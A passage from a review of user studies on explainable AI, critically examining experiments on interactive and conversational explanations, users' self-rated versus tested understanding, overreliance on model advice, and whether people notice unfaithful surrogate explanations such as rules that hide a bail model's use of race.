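| With background information | 15.90 | 15.05 |

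The interactive features made people more satisfied but didn't improve their scores. Background text seemed to help more, although its effect on scores fell just short of significance. The interactive features may have failed to improve scores partly because many of the questions asked people to interpret the cards, for instance by saying whether a feature had raised a customer's price. A page of alternative prices shows the effect of changing a feature, which isn't what a SHAP value measures.

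Bove and colleagues didn't ask participants how well they thought they understood the model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra satisfaction came with false confidence. The controls were also quite limited, since participants could look up alternatives for only one feature at a time. Some studies use the word "interactive" even more loosely. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), the interactive version was a flowchart with buttons that opened descriptions of its parts. Clicking them doesn't change the model's inputs, the cases shown or how the software computes the explanation.

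### Who controls the settings

Kölmel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of control from the effect of information. They recruited 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe, Germany, about half of them in computer science. Most knew something about AI but had little or no experience with explanation methods.

The participants studied a random forest trained on artificial data. The model predicted a yes-or-no outcome, F, from five numerical features, A to E. A, B and C affected F, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. The participants had to discover these relationships without relying on what they already knew about income or debt, because the names were abstract.

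For half an hour, participants could choose from ten cases, all with the same predicted outcome, and press a button as often as they liked to get ten counterfactual explanations at a time. The software searched for small changes to the case that would reverse the prediction. A slider for each feature, from −5 to +5, affected how readily the search would change that feature. At −5, the search never changed it.

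In the fixed condition, all the sliders were locked at zero. In the system-randomized condition, the software set new random values each time a participant asked for counterfactuals, with a 15% chance of excluding each feature. Participants could see these values but not change them. In the user-controlled condition, participants set the sliders themselves.

Afterwards, participants had to name the features that affected the outcome, predict the outcome for new cases, and say which change would reverse a prediction. They also rated their understanding, their confidence in the features they had named, and how demanding and frustrating the task was.

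| Average | Fixed | System-randomized | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in the features named (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Cases selected plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Share of features excluded | Not possible | 14% | 33% |
| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
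| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

The people who controlled the sliders explored about twice as much as those in the fixed condition, but the three groups did not differ significantly in tested understanding, confidence, or satisfaction with the explanations. The user-controlled group was significantly more frustrated than either of the others. Panigrahi and colleagues had also found that people could be overwhelmed when they had to work out which of their edits had caused which change.

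Kölmel and colleagues think that people excluded features to simplify the task. This is a sensible way to handle a complicated screen, but it can hide the effect of the excluded feature. People in the system-randomized condition spent the most time and requested the most counterfactuals per case. They may have been looking for a reason behind the slider values, which were random. A real tool could cause the same confusion if it changed its settings automatically without an explanation.

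The experiment had only about 21 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of user control on tested understanding, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.6 relative to the fixed condition. The gain in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was equivalent to 1.3 to 1.5 points out of 10. The Karlsruhe result therefore makes a gain of that size unlikely for this kind of control, though the two tests used different questions.

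The conditions didn't provide exactly the same amount of information either. People who could exclude features saw counterfactuals that the fixed sliders couldn't produce, and they generally requested more of them. Despite this advantage, they did no better than people in the fixed condition. The fixed condition was also more interactive than a printed chart, because people could choose cases and request new counterfactuals. The experiment therefore tested the value of adjusting an explanation's settings, but not the value of what-if editing, since nobody could enter a new case and see the model's prediction.

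### The task may not have been too easy

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that user control might have helped more on a harder task. Their model had only five features, two of which had no effect, and average scores were high in all three conditions. A bank's model might have dozens of features, and an officer who could exclude most of them might find the rest easier to understand.

However, participants still lost more than two points out of 10 on average, so they had room to improve. Their performance on individual parts of the test is harder to judge because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists two questions about reversing a prediction and three about predicting outcomes, but the average score on the reversal questions was above 2.3. The two counts were probably swapped.

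If so, participants correctly predicted between 69% and 79% of the outcomes for new cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores are too low to suggest that participants had mastered an easy task. In that case, only two questions measured whether people could predict the model's decisions, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Was it an illusion of explanatory depth?

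All three groups showed about the same understanding when tested, but people in the fixed condition rated their understanding 1.22 points higher than those who controlled the sliders. Kölmel and colleagues say this is consistent with an illusion of explanatory depth, because the people with the least control felt they understood the most. They cite earlier work on the illusion among laypeople using AI explanations, but Chromik and colleagues' experiment on it had no static group.

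The illusion is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't show that it occurred. People have the illusion if they overestimate their understanding. The fixed group rated theirs at 4.27, barely above the middle of the scale, and scored 77% on the test. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but these results don't look like obvious overestimation. The gap between the groups could equally mean that the people with sliders underestimated what they knew.

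Rozenblit and Keil checked whether people's ratings dropped after they tried to explain something. Kölmel and colleagues collected only one rating from each person, so they couldn't check for a drop.

The wording of the rating is also ambiguous. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works". The test was about the relationships between the features, but participants could reasonably have taken "the application's algorithm" to include the search for counterfactuals. People who had to operate five sliders had more of that algorithm to understand, so a lower rating might have been accurate.

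Frustration may also have lowered people's ratings of their own understanding. People who find a task difficult might think they haven't understood it, even when they have learned as much as everyone else. The user-controlled group found the task the most frustrating and demanding, and rated their own understanding lowest. But people in the system-randomized group were the least frustrated and still rated their understanding lower than the fixed group did, so frustration can't be the whole explanation.

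The difference in ratings is also less certain than the difference in frustration. The p-value for the comparison of all three groups was about 0.04, and the researchers tested several other outcomes. They had predicted that the system-randomized group would have the highest self-ratings, and proposed the illusion as an explanation only after seeing a different result. A larger experiment in which researchers predicted this pattern in advance would be much more convincing.

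Whatever the reason for the ratings, they are evidence that controlling an explanation doesn't always make people overconfident. But the experiment couldn't show whether people adjust an explanation until it matches what they already believe, because nobody has prior beliefs about feature C.

### Two accounts of the sliders

The paper gives contradictory descriptions of the sliders. According to its description of the screen, moving a slider up makes the software less likely to change that feature, but according to its description of the calculation, this should make the change more likely.

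The software looks for counterfactuals that reverse the prediction and keep this sum small:

Σ weight × (size of the change ÷ range of the feature)

A slider value of 0 corresponds to a weight of 1, and +5 to a weight close to 0. Suppose the search can reverse a prediction by moving either A or B across half of its range. With both sliders at 0, each change adds 0.5 to the sum. If the user moves A's slider to +5, the change to A adds almost nothing, so the search should change A rather than B.

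If the description of the screen is right, lowering a slider makes the software more likely to change the feature, except at −5, where the software doesn't change it at all. A participant who wanted C to change as much as possible might have dragged its slider all the way down and excluded it by accident. Some of the exclusions in the user-controlled condition could therefore have been mistakes rather than attempts to simplify the task.

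If the description of the calculation is right, the scale makes more sense, because lower values make a change less likely and −5 rules it out. But if the tutorial gave participants the other description, the sliders did the opposite of what they expected. Their frustration and low self-ratings would then be a reasonable response to a confusing tool, and weak evidence of what happens when people have control that works as they expect.

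The contradiction might be only an error in the paper, in which case it didn't affect the participants. The researchers have published the application's source code, so someone could check how the sliders worked, but they would also need to know what the tutorial said. Until someone checks both, the experiment is better evidence that these particular sliders didn't help than that user control doesn't help in general.

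### When interaction made people more confident

Taka, Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Does Interacting Help Users Better Understand the Structure of Probabilistic Models?*, found that interaction raised participants' confidence. The study used statistical models that describe how uncertain quantities depend on one another. The 26 participants saw a grid of charts showing random samples from each model. Half could also select a range of values for one variable and see how the other variables were distributed within that range.

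Participants answered 19 questions about three models, such as which variables were related and how one affected another, and rated their confidence in each answer. On simple models, the two groups did about equally well. The filter helped mainly with less familiar structures, such as a model that set the lower and upper limits of a random number at a − c and a + c. It also helped people recognise that one variable in the third model depended on another one level above it.

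In one question about the model with the two limits, the samples for two unrelated variables formed a cone on the chart, which may have misled people with the static version into seeing a relationship. People with the filter could select different ranges of one variable and see that the distribution of the other stayed much the same. They were considerably more accurate on this question.

Unequal information is less of a problem here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, because both groups saw charts of the same samples. People with the static version could in principle have divided up the cone by eye and reached the same conclusion, and the filter mostly made the information easier to see. Taka and colleagues also found no sign that extra time explained the interactive group's higher accuracy, although that group did spend longer on the simpler questions.

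The people with the filter were more confident overall, and part of this increase accompanied better answers. But on one question, about how two variables in the most complex model were related, they were noticeably more confident without being more accurate. This result is the closest evidence in these experiments that interaction caused false confidence.

This result comes from only one question out of 19, in an experiment with 13 people in each group, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also didn't involve a black-box model or a surrogate. The benefit for accuracy may not extend to other tasks. Taka and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on reasoning about probabilities. Adding interaction made no difference to accuracy in one and made people's performance worse in the other.

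Differences in the controls might explain why confidence went up in this experiment and self-ratings went down in Karlsruhe. Someone who filters samples or edits an applicant's details sees the answer to their question almost immediately. The Karlsruhe sliders changed how the software searched for counterfactuals, and participants had to work out what the new counterfactuals implied about the model. People may feel more confident when each action has a visible, easily understood result, whether or not they interpret it correctly.

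This explanation rests on comparisons between very different studies, and at least one result doesn't fully fit the idea that control over counterfactuals is unhelpful. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Suffian and others in which people understood a model better, and were more satisfied and trusting, when they could give feedback on counterfactuals. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to give participants the same model and questions, and vary only whether participants could edit cases, filter them or adjust the explanation's settings.

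The table compares what happened to people with more control with what happened to those with less.

| Study | What people could control | Tested understanding | Confidence or self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The details of an applicant | 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers out of 12 | Self-rating about 0.4 points higher out of 7 |
| Liu and colleagues | The details of a defendant or the words in a biography | Not tested; decisions no more accurate | Not measured; help seemed more useful on two of three datasets |
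| Bove and colleagues | The order of the explanations and which alternative prices to view | No improvement | Not measured; satisfaction higher |
| Taka and colleagues | A filter on samples from a statistical model | Better, mainly for unfamiliar structures | Confidence higher overall, on one question without better accuracy |
| Kölmel and colleagues | The settings of a search for counterfactuals | No significant difference (7.43 out of 10 with control, 7.73 with fixed settings) | Self-rating lower (3.05 out of 7 with control, 4.27 with fixed settings) |

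## Experiments comparing how well users think they understand with how well they do

If someone rates their understanding of a model at five out of seven and then correctly predicts only two of its next eight outputs, they probably overestimated their understanding. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people with little knowledge of AI do this. They adapted the procedure Rozenblit and Keil had used to test people's understanding of zippers for an interactive table of SHAP explanations.

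### A loan table shaded by SHAP values

Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. The tool, SHAPTable, showed 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet-like table, one per row, with a random forest's prediction of each borrower's risk of default. Red cells marked values that raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue cells marked values that lowered it. Stronger colours meant larger effects, and hovering over a cell gave the exact figure. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points.

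Users could sort the table, draw another 16 requests, or make up an applicant and see the forest's prediction. The forest was small by a bank's standards. It used seven features with two to four possible values each, which allowed only 384 different inputs (2⁵ × 3 × 4).

Chromik and colleagues ran the study twice. In one version, 40 people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator. In the other, 107 people with degrees, recruited online, worked alone. Everyone rated their understanding several times on the same seven-point scale, where one meant being able to name the features, four meant understanding their relative importance, and seven meant understanding the effect of each value and how the features interact.

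| When people rated their understanding | Moderated | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Participants took an eight-question test after studying the explanations. Six questions described an applicant and asked which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, the predicted risk fell into. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, about one more than the 1.86 expected from guessing.

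Participants knew slightly more than that suggests, because their wrong answers tended to be close to correct. The average error was 1.07 ranges in the moderated group and 1.22 in the online group, compared with 1.7 for guessing. The online group spent less than half as long exploring the table (3.8 minutes versus 9.8) and made larger errors, but was more confident in its answers.

### Why the ratings fell

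Trying to explain the model lowered ratings in the moderated group, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments. After writing 50 to 100 words about the model, 19 of the 40 people rated their understanding lower. In the online group, the average rating barely changed. Chromik and colleagues suggest that explaining corrects people's self-ratings only if they try hard enough, and the moderated group did spend longer writing. But the two groups also came from different places, and people may be more modest when somebody is watching.

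Online participants' ratings dropped only after they saw their results, when 72 of the 107 lowered their rating. Repetition alone can't explain the drop, because the ratings had stayed nearly level for the previous three stages. Participants had evidently expected to do better, and even those who got five of the eight questions right tended to lower their ratings.

That is evidence of overestimation, but it isn't quite the same as the original illusion. Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning that they had failed a test. Participants may also have changed their idea of what counts as understanding. A rating of four meant knowing which features mattered most, but a correct test answer had to give the predicted risk to within 20 percentage points. That requires knowledge nearer the top of the scale, so a person could deserve a four and still get most of the questions wrong.

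The final online average of 3.64 supports this reading, because it was lower than the 4.33 people gave before they saw any explanations. By the end they had explored the table and seen the correct test answers, each with a SHAP explanation, so they presumably knew more than when they started. Their standards must have risen, their first rating must have been too high, or both.

The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 when people first used the SHAP table is also ambiguous. It would be false confidence if they had learned nothing, but there is no way to check because nobody took a test before seeing the explanations. Having more time with the data may also have contributed to the rise.

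The study can't show whether interaction caused people to overestimate their understanding, because everyone had the same interactive controls and no group saw a fixed version of the table. Other studies don't suggest a consistent effect of interaction. Most participants in the Waterloo diabetes study scored higher on the test than they rated themselves, and Kölmel and colleagues found lower self-ratings among people who controlled the sliders.

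Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest that the controls could both help and mislead. They often spotted a case with an unusual colour, copied it into the simulator and changed one value at a time. All six realised that features interacted, which a single SHAP chart would not have shown them. But they misjudged how much the interactions mattered, and some remembered what they found as oversimplified rules. For example, the rule that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk left out another feature that affected the prediction. Some also assumed that a feature's effect always ran in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

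### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

SHAPTable's explanations didn't directly describe a model's general behaviour, so users had to work it out from individual cases. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice when an explanation doesn't contain the answer to a question. They showed 200 people four types of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. Half of the participants had a decision tree and the rest had a logistic regression. Both models were simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was perfectly faithful and any false belief had to come from the reader.

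For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For example, a bar chart showed how much the model relied on each feature overall. Participants could tell from the chart whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show whether a feature raised or lowered it.

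In the table, the 39% comes from the paper and the other figures in the last column follow from its regression results.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct that it didn't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | About 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% | About 27% |

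Random guessing among the three options would have been right 33% of the time, so people did worse than guessing with three of the four explanations. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but on average people chose it fewer than two times. They may have assumed that every test question must have a definite answer. They may also have relied on general knowledge, such as the link between being overweight and diabetes. That would still be a mistake about the model, and a loan officer could make a similar one by relying on beliefs about debt.

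When the explanation contained the answer, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, for all four types of explanation. When it didn't, the people who were wrong were more confident. This difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

Part of this result has a less worrying possible explanation. Participants may have chosen "cannot infer" because they felt unsure, and the researchers would then have marked them as both correct and unconfident. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average. But that check compares people rather than individual answers, so it could miss a generally confident person who chose "cannot infer" only for the one statement that puzzled them.

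Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most likely to mislead them, but the evidence better supports a weaker claim, that finding an explanation easy doesn't protect people from reading too much into it. Participants rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand and often read too much into both, but they did so about as much with the model itself, which they found hard. Only the counterfactual led to significantly fewer mistakes than the others. Participants who did well on what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what was missing.

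Nothing in this study was interactive, but the map shows what a user of a what-if editor would find by moving two sliders through every combination of positions. The researchers had picked the two features at random from those the model used, yet participants tended to think they were the most important of the seven. A loan officer who spends ten minutes on the income and debt sliders could easily conclude that those two features matter most because they were the ones the officer moved.

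### Explanations that answer questions

Some newer tools let users type questions about a model instead of looking for the right chart. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several such tools with a dashboard. Its 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They judged each applicant without help, then saw a model's advice and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was right on seven of the ten.

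One group of about 61 people saw only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with tabs for five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if editing. A third got the same explanations by pressing buttons in a chat window with a scripted assistant. A fourth had a version of that assistant that steered them towards the features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The fifth could type anything to an assistant running on GPT-4, now an old language model.

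| Group | Final decisions correct | Agreed with the model | Switched when only the model was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted assistant | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted assistant with steering | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

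The last column measures resistance to overreliance. People who saw only the advice kept a correct answer 57% of the time when the model contradicted it. Every group with explanations kept correct answers significantly less often. The group with the language model had the lowest rate, which was significantly lower than the dashboard group's but not significantly lower than those of the groups with scripted assistants. These percentages are based on few decisions per person, because the model was wrong only three times and a case counted only if the participant started with the right answer.

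The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the conversational interface improved understanding. Self-rated understanding didn't differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted assistants, and He and colleagues conclude that their hypothesis about understanding was unsupported. People with the dashboard or a scripted assistant found the system more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice, but conversation had no significant advantage over the dashboard on that measure either.

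The language-model group also scored lowest on what the paper calls objective feature understanding, significantly below the other three groups with explanations. This measure has the same flaw as Liu and colleagues' question about features, because participants named the three features that had most influenced their own decisions, not the model's. He and colleagues compared these choices with SHAP's ranking for the model, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would get a low score. Oddly, the language-model group had looked at SHAP explanations more often than the groups with scripted assistants.

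### An illusion that nobody measured

He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. On this account, people with explanations felt they understood the model, so they trusted it too much and gave up correct answers. This is reasonable, and the paper mostly presents it as a hypothesis. But like Kölmel and colleagues, the researchers collected self-ratings only once, at the end, so they couldn't check whether the ratings dropped.

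One result does fit the hypothesis. People who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the features were less likely to keep a correct answer against the model's advice, with a correlation of −0.29. But the correlation was almost the same, −0.30, for people whose features matched SHAP's ranking. If an illusion were responsible, people who did know what drove the model should have been more likely to keep their correct answers. A simpler explanation is that some people adopted the model's reasoning along with its answers, which would raise their scores on both measures and make them less likely to disagree with the model.

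The results for trust fit even less well with the idea that a fluent assistant made people trust the model too much. The language-model group overrelied the most but tended to report less trust in the system than the other groups given explanations, though the difference wasn't significant.

Other causes are possible. Some people asked the assistant for its own opinion, for example "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?", and may have treated it as a second adviser instead of a way to examine the first. The language-model group also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the advice-only group, and may have tired of arguing. He and colleagues added the language-model group later as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so chance differences between people recruited at different times could also have contributed.

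The experiment can't show that interactivity caused the overreliance either. All four groups with explanations had interactive ones, and the advice-only group had no explanations, so a static SHAP chart might have had the same effect.

### Conversation compared with fixed text

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Its 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. The model made some implausible errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. All participants saw charts of the model's own curves rather than a surrogate's. Half could also question a language-model assistant, and the other half had a list of written questions and answers.

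Participants practised on 16 cases with feedback on the correct answers. The researchers then took the assistance away, gave participants new cases to predict, and asked multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong. Because participants could no longer query the assistant for answers, the test measured what they had learned.

| Average result | Conversation | Fixed text | Comparison |
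|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's behaviour correct | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about its errors correct | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Because the effect they observed was small, Kruschel and colleagues say they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. That seems too confident for a study of 42 people. For the first row, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 percentage points worse with conversation to 15 points better, so a real gain of one question in eight would fit the data. Participants also made only modest use of the help they had, which would hide any benefit.

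*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) has even less statistical weight, because only five of its ten participants gave usable answers. Those five generally rated a chat assistant as easier to understand than a dashboard with the same explanations. But when asked what model was making the predictions about heart disease, one of them named the language model that ran the chat instead of the decision tree. With the dashboard, when asked which feature mattered most for a particular patient, all five gave the one that mattered most across all patients.

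### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Studies that collect only ratings tend to favour whatever makes people feel informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people to rate explanation charts with and without a description written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The descriptions raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points, both out of five. The gain appeared in all seven scenarios and was largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

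Truss and colleagues conclude that language models can provide a useful layer of interpretation. They may be right, but they did not test participants' understanding. People could have given the same ratings to a description that merely sounded clear as to one that taught them how to read the chart. The study by He and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since their language-model assistant looked much worse on measures of how people acted than on measures of how they felt.

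Users' ratings of their own understanding can replace tests only if the two correlate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify charts of data over time, using highlighted regions as explanations. Some participants saw highlights that were partly wrong. Self-ratings correlated with test scores only when the highlights were fully correct. This result was exploratory, but if it replicates, ratings are least informative when an explanation is unfaithful. A designer who doesn't know how faithful a surrogate is can't safely treat users' satisfaction as evidence that they understand the model.

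People can pass a prediction test without understanding the model. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. The same could easily happen with loans. Suppose a model uses only income, and most applicants with low incomes also have high debts. An officer who believes the model uses only debt will predict most of its decisions correctly, but will be wrong about an applicant with a high income and a large debt. To catch this error, a test needs cases where the two rules give different results, and a random sample of past applicants may contain very few.

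Results also depend on which questions people are asked. Xuan and colleagues' map of predictions would look excellent in a test of what it showed, with 85% of answers correct, but poor in a test of whether people knew its limits. Many experiments test only whether people understand what an explanation shows, so they can miss people who understand it perfectly well but then draw a conclusion it doesn't support.

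Good decisions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Kruschel and colleagues' participants predicted bike rentals better than the model did but answered only about half of the questions about the model correctly. They could have improved on its predictions by using what they already knew, such as that few people cycle in strong winds. Better decisions are useful whatever their source, but they don't show that the explanations worked.

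In He and colleagues' loan task, a participant who ignored every explanation and always copied the model's advice would have learned nothing about how the model worked, but would have got 70% of the decisions right. That is better than the average in any of the five groups, which ranged from 62% to 67%. This participant would look like the best user of the tool on accuracy but the worst possible user on overreliance, because they would never keep a correct answer against the model's advice.

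The result depends on which cases the researchers chose. A pilot study had found that people working alone got about 60% of them right, so a model that was right 70% of the time was usually more accurate than they were. If the model had been right only half of the time, people would have done better to rely on their own judgment than to copy it. A bank applying such findings therefore needs to know how accurate its model is and how accurate its staff are without it.

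To detect false confidence, researchers need to measure what people think they know and what they do know on the same scale. They can't subtract a score of 2.66 out of eight from a rating of 4.75 out of seven. Chromik and colleagues could have asked people how many of the eight questions they expected to get right, before the test and again before showing them the results. Someone who expected six and got three would have overestimated by three, whatever they meant by "understanding". Asking this of people randomly assigned to a fixed or an interactive version of the same table would also show whether the controls widened the gap.

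## Experiments on whether users notice an unfaithful explanation

A user can reject an unfaithful explanation only if something about it looks wrong. This is a weak safeguard, because an unfaithful explanation can look as sensible as a faithful one, or more sensible if the model's real reasons are strange or objectionable. To find out what users notice, researchers measure how faithful a set of explanations is, show the explanations to users, and ask how much they trust the model.

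### Four descriptions of a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about how US judges decide on bail. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and failures to appear in court.

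The researchers then trained a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the jail and court records. The model was a set of if-then rules, so they could show it directly to some of the students. Others saw one of three surrogates, also written as rules. Each of the 41 students in the main study saw one version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

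| What the students saw | Race and gender in the rules | Jail and court records in the rules | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently didn't deter them. The paper's wording suggests they also saw each surrogate's fidelity, in which case they got no warning from a figure of 98%.

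The students could not have learned from the screen that the model used race, so they weren't careless to miss it. They judged the rules by the features in them, which is reasonable when an explanation is faithful.

The students misunderstood the model's reasons much more than its decisions. A model that followed the last surrogate's rules would make the same decision as the original for 98% of defendants. If the original treated Black defendants more harshly, the rule-following model that the students were willing to deploy would probably do so too. Leaving race out of the rules doesn't make the outcomes fair, and a student who thought it did would have been mistaken even if the explanation had been perfectly faithful.

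### How a surrogate can match the decisions and name the wrong feature

A surrogate can do this whenever two features usually go together. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone under 30 and approves everyone else. Here are 1,000 past applicants, sorted by age and by years in the current job:

| | Under five years in the job | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 390 | 10 |
| 30 or over | 10 | 590 |

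A surrogate with the single rule "refuse if under five years in the job" matches the model on 390 + 590 = 980 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%. But the rule doesn't mention age, the only feature the model uses. A loan officer who thinks it wrong to refuse people for being young would see nothing in the rule to object to.

The software can give an unfaithful explanation without anyone intending it, because age and job match the model's outputs almost equally well. A rule about age would match every decision, so the software should prefer it. But if the software has divided age into bands with a boundary at 40 instead of 30, the rule about jobs could easily match better.

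Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that in the extreme case, where the two features always agree, the surrogate has 100% fidelity while using only the wrong feature. No test on past applicants could reveal this.

The error matters once somebody acts on the explanation. If the model refuses a 22-year-old who then stays in the same job for five years, it will refuse them again at 27. The surrogate's fidelity would also fall sharply if the bank began lending to many older people who had just changed careers.

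### Noticing nonsense

The students had seen unfaithful but plausible explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested explanations that made no sense, and varied the model's accuracy separately. Participants classified 15 tweets as offensive or not, then classified them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, and the worst had learned from reversed labels.

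Some participants saw only the classifier's answers, while others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet. Faithful highlights marked the words that mattered most to the classifier, which gave the same answer at least 97% of the time when given only those words. Unfaithful highlights marked random words.

The 286 people with valid responses filled in a questionnaire about their trust. The researchers also measured trust through behaviour. They looked at cases where someone had classified a tweet correctly but the classifier was wrong, and calculated the share in which the person switched to the classifier's answer.

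| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Self-reported trust | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

Classifier accuracy affected self-reported trust more than explanation fidelity did. People reported more trust in the more accurate classifiers regardless of the explanation. Fidelity made a clear difference to self-reported trust only for the 76% classifier, where random highlights also lowered self-rated understanding from 3.8 to 2.9 out of five. With the best classifier, people reported the same trust whether the highlights were faithful or random.

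The observed results are harder to interpret. People who saw the best classifier without highlights said they trusted it most, but they were the least likely to accept its mistakes. People who saw it with faithful highlights accepted its mistakes six times as often. However, this classifier made so few mistakes that each person had about one chance to accept one, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the observed measure ambiguous.

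Accuracy may have mattered most because participants could judge it themselves, since they could read the tweets and had just classified them. A loan officer doesn't find out for years whether an applicant repays, and so has little besides the explanation to judge the model by.

People who disliked the random highlights may also have been reacting to how silly they looked. A faithful highlight would look just as silly if the classifier depended on an irrelevant word. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept unfaithful highlights that looked meaningful, but the bail study suggests they would.

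Baer and colleagues removed this cue by using artificial charts that nobody had expectations about. Participants practised on 20 charts, predicting the simulated AI's answer to each before seeing it, then took a test on 20 more. People whose highlights overlapped the correct region by 70% did worse than people with fully correct highlights, but people with 55% overlap did no worse than those with 70%. The result for 85% overlap was inconclusive. Small errors in an explanation may therefore do little harm, though even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

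Users may find it easier to notice an unfaithful explanation when they see it next to a faithful one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged headlines suggested by a language model, some with deliberately false justifications. The false justifications made no significant difference to trust when participants rated the suggestions one at a time, but participants ranked the suggestions with false justifications lower when they saw them side by side with the others. Sharma and colleagues assume that the model's ordinary justifications were true, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. A bank's dashboard normally shows one explanation, so the officer is in the same position as participants rating suggestions one at a time.

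### Why people who understood a biased model trusted it less

A chart's design affects whether people notice a problem with the model, even when the numbers in the chart are the same. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed people a loan model that approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each participant saw the model's decisions on seven cases, including an otherwise identical man and woman who got different decisions. The researchers used six kinds of chart and standardised the importance values across them.

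After each case, participants answered questions about the model's decision and the features behind it, whether the model was biased, and how much they trusted it. The table gives average total scores for the 438 people in this part of the study.

| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
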